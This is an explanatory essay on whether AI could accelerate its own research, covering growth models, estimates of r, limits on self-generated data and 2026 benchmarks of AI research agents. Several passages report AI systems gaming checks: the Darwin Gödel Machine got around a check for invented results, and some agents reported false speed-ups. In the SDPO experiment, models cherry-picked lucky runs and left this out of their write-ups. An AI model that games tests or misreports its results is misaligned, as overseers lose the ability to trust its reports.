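In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine cleverer than any person could design even better machines, and that "there would then unquestionably be an intelligence explosion". Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, later extended the argument and popularised the term "recursive self-improvement". The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a "Gödel machine", a program that rewrites its own code only after proving that the change will help. 卡皮巴拉在硅谷 (2026) points out in the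 Chinese-language overview *AI是怎么“自己教自己”的？* that such proofs are almost impossible in real engineering. Researchers now make a change, test it and keep it if the score improves, so their results depend on how good the test is.

Some people apply the term "self-improvement" to any technology that contributes to its own improvement, which would include almost every tool. According to The Decoder, Anthropic in June 2026 reserved "full" recursive self-improvement for an AI system that designs its own successor without human help, and said that this hadn't happened yet. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* avoids the term and examines whether AI progress would keep accelerating if the number of people and chips stayed fixed. Progress might not accelerate even if AI systems designed their successors alone, because each new design could take longer than the last.

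Four cases are worth keeping apart.

AI can be a tool for human teams, who decide what to work on and what to keep. Yang's mergedog is one example, and Meta's agents that write kernels to an engineer's specification are another. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which people were randomly assigned Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6 and had eight hours of working time to speed up a fine-tuning script. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times from the newer model alone.

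A strong model can also produce data for a weaker one, as in Stanford's Alpaca, Meta's Autodata and RSIBench-Data (where Claude Opus 4.8 supplied the solutions). In July 2026 OpenAI said that GPT-5.6 Sol had post-trained a smaller model called Luna. This kind of training saves researchers time and improves cheap models, but Luna doesn't have to surpass Sol, so repeating the process won't necessarily improve the best models.

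In the third case, a model produces data or software that yields a stronger successor. AlphaEvolve, which runs on Gemini models, did this on a small scale by speeding up Gemini's training. Constitutional AI did it with data, by training a model on its own corrected answers. In July 2026 Weco AI released AIDE², in which one agent spent eight days rewriting another agent's code. 卡皮巴拉在硅谷 reports that the rewritten agent beat a version that engineers had tuned for two years, though Weco claims only the lowest level of self-improvement for this result.

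The last case is a loop that accelerates without more people or chips. None of the systems described so far has done this. Anthropic's recent acceleration doesn't show that it has happened either, since leading AI companies have kept adding people and chips.

### The condition for acceleration

A simple model shows what the loop requires. Let A be the level of software, meaning how much capability a company gets from a given number of chips. This includes better data as well as better code. Let L be research labour. Software then grows at the proportional rate

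g = c × Lᵃ × A⁻ᵇ

where c is a constant, a measures how much extra labour helps, and b measures how much harder improvements become as the easy ones run out.

If AI does all the research, better software also means more research labour, because the same chips can run more AI researchers or better ones. Suppose L grows in proportion to A. Replacing L with A, and absorbing the constant into c, gives

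g = c × Aᵃ⁻ᵇ

Growth speeds up as A rises if a is greater than b. Economists write this condition as r > 1, where r = a/b. If r is 1.25, every doubling of research labour eventually produces 1.25 doublings of software.

Now suppose AI does only a fraction f of the work and people, H, do the rest. If the two combine as L = H¹⁻ᶠ × Aᶠ, then

g = c × Hᵃ⁽¹⁻ᶠ⁾ × Aᵃᶠ⁻ᵇ

With H fixed, growth speeds up only if af > b, which is equivalent to f > 1/r. At r = 1.25, AI has to do more than 80% of the work for growth to speed up.

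For example, take a = 1 and b = 0.8, and suppose the first doubling of software takes a year. Each later doubling takes 2ᵇ⁻ᵃᶠ times as long as the one before.

| Share of the work AI does | First doubling | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 12 months | 13.8 | 15.8 | 18.2 |
| 80% | 12 months | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 100% | 12 months | 10.4 | 9.1 | 7.9 |

At 100%, doubling times shorten so quickly that the formula reaches infinity in just under eight years. Physical limits would prevent that, but progress could be very fast before it reached them.

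These results assume that plentiful AI labour can make up for scarce human labour. If research needs the two in fixed proportions, people doing the remaining 10% of the work can support at most ten times the original amount of research. With the same a and b, growth could jump to ten times its old rate. But L would then stop rising while improvements kept getting harder to find, so growth would fall back to its old rate once software had improved by a factor of 10^(1/0.8), or about 18. The loop wouldn't sustain itself, however high r was.

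An acceleration can also end because one kind of improvement runs out. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* gives the example of kernels, which can become at most twice as efficient if they already run at half their maximum efficiency. Training Olmo 3's larger model used 43% of the chips' theoretical capacity, so even perfect kernels and scheduling would have made the same calculations at most 2.3 times as fast. Gains from better data have no such obvious limit.

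### Estimates of r

The paper estimates r by dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. It counts both labour and chips for experiments as research effort. It assumes that software efficiency and research effort have each tripled every year, so r is ln 3 / ln 3 = 1, which is on the borderline. But the same calculation gives very different values of r with other published figures for software efficiency.

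| Yearly gain in software efficiency | Source of the estimate | r | Share of the work AI must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | Gundlach and colleagues, small training runs | 0.37 | No share is enough |
| 2.5 times | Gundlach and colleagues, large training runs | 0.83 | No share is enough |
| 3 times | Ho and colleagues, pretraining | 1.00 | No share is enough |
| 3.5 times | Whitfill and colleagues, all of training | 1.14 | More than 88% |
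| 10 times | Epoch AI, all of training | 2.10 | More than 48% |

Research effort is just as uncertain. Companies don't publish how they divide spending among staff, experiments and running AI researchers, so nobody can weight the three properly. The estimate also ignores growth in the use of AI agents. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used for internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. If that counts as research effort, effort has recently grown faster than the estimate assumes, so r could be lower. The method also works only when software has been improving at a steady rate, which may no longer be true.

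Past values of r also come from a period when staff and chips grew together, so they may overstate what extra labour would achieve with a fixed supply of chips.

The paper also sets out a test that doesn't require L to grow in step with A. Let u be the proportional rise in research effort for each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index. On this index, a gain in software efficiency adds about 6.5 points for each unit of ln A. The condition is then

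r × u × 6.5 > 1

If r = 1, u has to exceed about 0.15. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

The available evidence points to a smaller effect. Opus 4.8 is 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies hadn't clearly shown that AI made engineers any faster. Anthropic's engineers have since reported being four times as productive with AI. That works out to about 9% per point, compounded, and the fourfold figure is probably too high. But 9% is an average over the whole period, and according to the paper, the effect has been increasing.

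The fraction f is no easier to measure. In a first attempt, Epoch AI divided AI research into more than sixty tasks and rated each from 0 to 5 for how far current AI automates it. But counting the automated tasks wouldn't give f, because one task that only people can do, such as deciding which project to stop, may affect the results more than dozens of routine ones.

### Where new information comes from

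There is an objection to any loop in which a model produces its own training data: it can't teach itself what it doesn't know. Information theory makes this precise. Let W be the facts about the world, M the model, and S the text it writes without outside help. If I(W; M) measures how much the model reveals about the world, then

I(W; S) ≤ I(W; M)

Text generated by a model can't contain more information about the world than the model already has. A model that has never seen a bank's internal lending rules can write a thousand plausible versions of them, but nothing in those versions shows which one the bank uses. Model collapse is a separate problem, in which the model also loses some of the information it had.

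The objection is weaker for mathematics and code. Someone who knows the rules of arithmetic may never have worked out 7,919 × 6,841, but the answer follows from the rules. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned to play Go far better than people by playing against itself, which was possible because the rules determine who has won. R1-Zero learned mathematics from checked answers alone. Both systems found results that followed from information they already had, and a reliable check identified the successes.

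Without such a check, self-teaching is much less reliable. In R-Zero, a model writes its own questions and treats its most common answer to each as the correct label. Suppose a question has two possible answers and the model makes nine independent attempts, each with a 70% chance of being right. The majority is then right about 90% of the time, so training on it helps. If the chance is only 30%, the majority is right about 10% of the time, and training reinforces the mistake. As the questions get harder, the model usually gets more of them wrong. 卡皮巴拉在硅谷 lists worsening labels as a known problem with R-Zero.

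For the data and software work described so far, new information enters from five places.

| Source | What it adds | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Running a program | Whether code works, and how fast | Some faults appear only in long runs or on other chips |
| Verifiers | Whether an answer passes a test | A model can learn to exploit gaps in the test |
| Experiments | Whether a dataset or method improves a model | Chips and time |
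| Users | What people need, and where the model fails them | Feedback can be slow, private or mistaken |
| Human experts | Standards and procedures that no public text records | Cost, and the supply of experts |

An AI system can collect the first three without more people. That is why progress in kernels has been so fast, and why AutoData could test 800 small models in one search. Checks can also fail inside a self-improving loop. The Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that modifies its own code, got around a check for invented results, and AIDE² produced false speed-ups, as Sakana's kernel writer had done. According to 卡皮巴拉在硅谷, hidden tests work better against this than instructions not to cheat.

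Researchers also develop their judgement about which experiment to run next by running experiments. *Research is exploration*, a forum comment, argues that this judgement comes from experience of what has worked and goes out of date as the field changes. If so, better AI researchers would still need to keep running experiments to stay good at choosing them. How many they would need depends on how well lessons from one set of experiments apply to the next.

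### Choosing experiments

In most studies of data and kernels, people chose the problem and the measure of success. In three tests from 2026, AI systems took on more of a researcher's work. They did well when the problem and measure were fixed, and much worse when they had to find a new idea.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tests how well models design experiments and learn from the results. The model under test acts as the researcher but can't write any experiment code. It describes each experiment to a coding agent running on Opus 4.8, which carries it out and reports back. This separates the quality of the model's choices from its programming skill. Each of the eight tasks allows 40 hours of computing on one H100 chip and 120 hours in total.

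The tasks are secret, but the paper describes one that the team didn't use. The researcher has to choose 500 million tokens of training text from about 5 billion tokens of raw web pages in nine languages. The score is the average loss across all nine, so German, with 1.2 billion tokens available, counts no more than Zulu, with 12 million. Giving each language an equal share, about 55 million tokens, would mean repeating the Zulu text more than four times. The researcher has to find out whether that helps, which pages to drop, and in what order to use the rest.

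For comparison, 24 human experts used the same coding agent, with at least two experts on each task and no AI help in designing experiments. Jaffe and Sherburn compared the computing used in the best human attempt on each task with the computing a model needed to match it. If the person used 40 hours of computing and the model reached the same score in 20, the model's multiplier is 2. Opus 5.5 averaged 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. An average run cost $282, compared with $9,123 for a human expert, including pay.

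The multiplier of the best models has doubled about every three months since December 2025. Their final scores, regardless of speed, have doubled only every 14.6 months, with no sign of speeding up. Newer models therefore reach a good result much sooner, but the best result they can reach is improving more slowly.

The experts were also better at telling a real gain from luck. The strongest of them first measured how much scores varied between identical runs, then ignored any improvement smaller than that. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment. On four tasks, Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method, as happens in much real research. Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, but with so few tasks, the drop could be due to chance. The human experts could see their scores, so the comparison puts the model at a disadvantage.

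TasteVal may overstate what models can do at an AI company, because its tasks are small and quick to score. Even so, it matters for the acceleration condition. A model that needs fewer experiments gets more research out of the same chips, which the earlier calculation left out. With this effect included, Jaffe and Sherburn's assumptions give

u = γk + 0.151x

Here k is the share of research spending used to run AI researchers, x is the share spent on experiments, and γ measures how much one index point adds to the value of AI labour. Published estimates of γ range from 0.15 to 0.3. With γ = 0.225 and spending split equally between AI researchers and experiments, u is 0.188, above the threshold of about 0.154. If a third of the budget is spent on people and the rest is split equally between AI researchers and experiments, u falls to 0.125, below the threshold.

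On these figures, the loop sustains itself if AI does nearly all the research, but usually doesn't if people still do a third of it. The calculation assumes that the recent trend continues and applies to far larger experiments, so it is more useful for deciding what to measure than for predicting when acceleration will start.

### Finding new ideas

TasteVal gives everyone the problem to work on. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), a separate test with a similar name, had models choose between pairs of proposals for AI safety research. Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers 60% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The researchers agreed with one another an estimated 77% of the time. The test measures agreement with experts and doesn't show which proposals would have worked.

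To look for new ideas, Jaffe and Sherburn also had another model label 540 of the models' final submissions by how original they were. Most used known recipes or combined known parts, some changed a part, and none contained a new part. The human experts' submissions contained no new parts either. Of these, 20% followed a known recipe, 72% combined known parts and 8% changed a part. Inventing something may be a poor use of 40 hours on one chip, so TasteVal doesn't show that people are better at it.

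Epoch AI tested invention more directly. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment based on a recent human-written paper on post-training, which the models hadn't seen. The paper's method, SDPO, trains a model on lessons from its own earlier mistakes. Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each had 3,000 GPU-hours and no internet access, and had to invent a method that improved on a strong existing one by about as much as SDPO did.

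GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain on a generous reading. But it slowed training, and at equal running times it achieved 15%. Most of the method seems to have come from earlier work. Fable 5's method didn't improve performance.

Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both made their results look better than they were by repeating nearly identical runs and keeping the luckiest. Their records show they knew this would inflate the scores. Fable 5 described the repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Its write-up barely mentioned them, and GPT-5.6 Sol's left them out. A company that relied on such reports would need people to check every result, which would use up much of the time it had saved.

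Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, probably had the SDPO paper in their training data but didn't match its result. This suggests that carrying out an idea is also difficult.

The comparison with people is harder on the AI than it looks, because Epoch AI chose a paper that had succeeded. Nobody knows how many human teams with 3,000 GPU-hours would have found anything as good. The comparison also covers only one invention. A fairer test would give several human teams the same problem, budget and starting code as the AI.

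In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents even more freedom. They took the research questions from two unpublished papers, one about the personalities of language models and the other about detecting when a model's data has changed. For each question, an agent running on Opus 4.8 had six days, access to chips and $3,000 of model use to produce a paper fit for a leading conference. The researchers who wrote the original papers graded the results 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

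The agents did all the engineering. They repaired faulty machines, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote code that reproduced every result. Kirgis and colleagues had surveyed collaborators beforehand, and most expected the agents to get stuck on technical errors.

The agents failed mainly at deciding what to do. One planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both started with reasonable ideas, much like the original researchers', then rejected them after tests on small datasets they had made up or picked by hand. An agent that chooses poor test data can reject a good idea. Both stopped with more than half of their model budget unspent.

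Each agent could ask another AI system to review its drafts, and the reviewers found many of the same faults that the human graders did. The agents responded by adding caveats to their claims instead of designing better experiments. If AI reviewers can reliably recognise good research, companies could use their judgements as a reward for training AI systems to do better research. But both papers were bad, so the study didn't test whether the reviewers would recognise a good one.

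Two papers are a small sample. The graders had already answered the questions in their own way, and they knew that AI had written the papers. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software failed in similar ways. Stronger models have come out since, including Opus 5.5, which did best on TasteVal.

### What will set the pace

Some people think automating this work is enough to start a loop of self-improvement, even if AI never has a great idea. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, argues in Import AI's *Automating AI Research* (2026) that AI can already automate a major part of AI research. He gave a 60% chance that a system able to build its own successor will exist by the end of 2028. In a reply to a reader, he accepted that there is little evidence of AI producing insights that change a field, but he is very confident that its engineering will keep improving. Mowshowitz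 (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reads METR's findings on Anthropic as showing no clear bottleneck. He says a "naive extrapolation" puts full self-improvement perhaps less than a year away.

Automated data work matters to this view because it could keep supplying the data the next model needs. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* suggests that better filtering of pretraining text may be a one-time gain, while post-training data could keep growing if AI helps design the reinforcement learning environments. A stronger model would then write harder tasks, which would train a still stronger model. The agents in AutoDataBench could do parts of this, but most of the tasks they produced were the wrong difficulty, and Meta's system relied on a model much stronger than the one it trained.

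Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who worked on the study by Kirgis and colleagues, expect slower progress. In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (2026), they write that agents will speed up work that has a clear score, such as making existing systems more efficient, but that this alone won't lead to broad self-improvement. Progress may also depend on data from real-world experiments, which take time however fast the AI is. New bottlenecks can also appear. For example, the need for high-quality reinforcement learning environments became clear only after companies had found a use for them.

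The two sides disagree mostly about whether progress on work that a program can check will spread to work that a program can't check. If it does, a model that gets better at mathematics and code will also get better at writing useful tasks in law or medicine. If it doesn't, AI could improve very quickly at optimising software while companies still depend on experts and customers for everything else. Researchers could test this by training two copies of a leading model, one on legal tasks written by lawyers and the other on legal tasks the model wrote itself. Lawyers would then grade both copies on new cases.

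Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for AI-accelerated progress, which applies if the company either observes a large enough speed-up or expects one. In an amended filing for its stock-market listing, dated 10 November 2026, Anthropic said it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expects from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". The threshold is about the speed of progress, so a company could meet it while still relying on more staff and chips every year.
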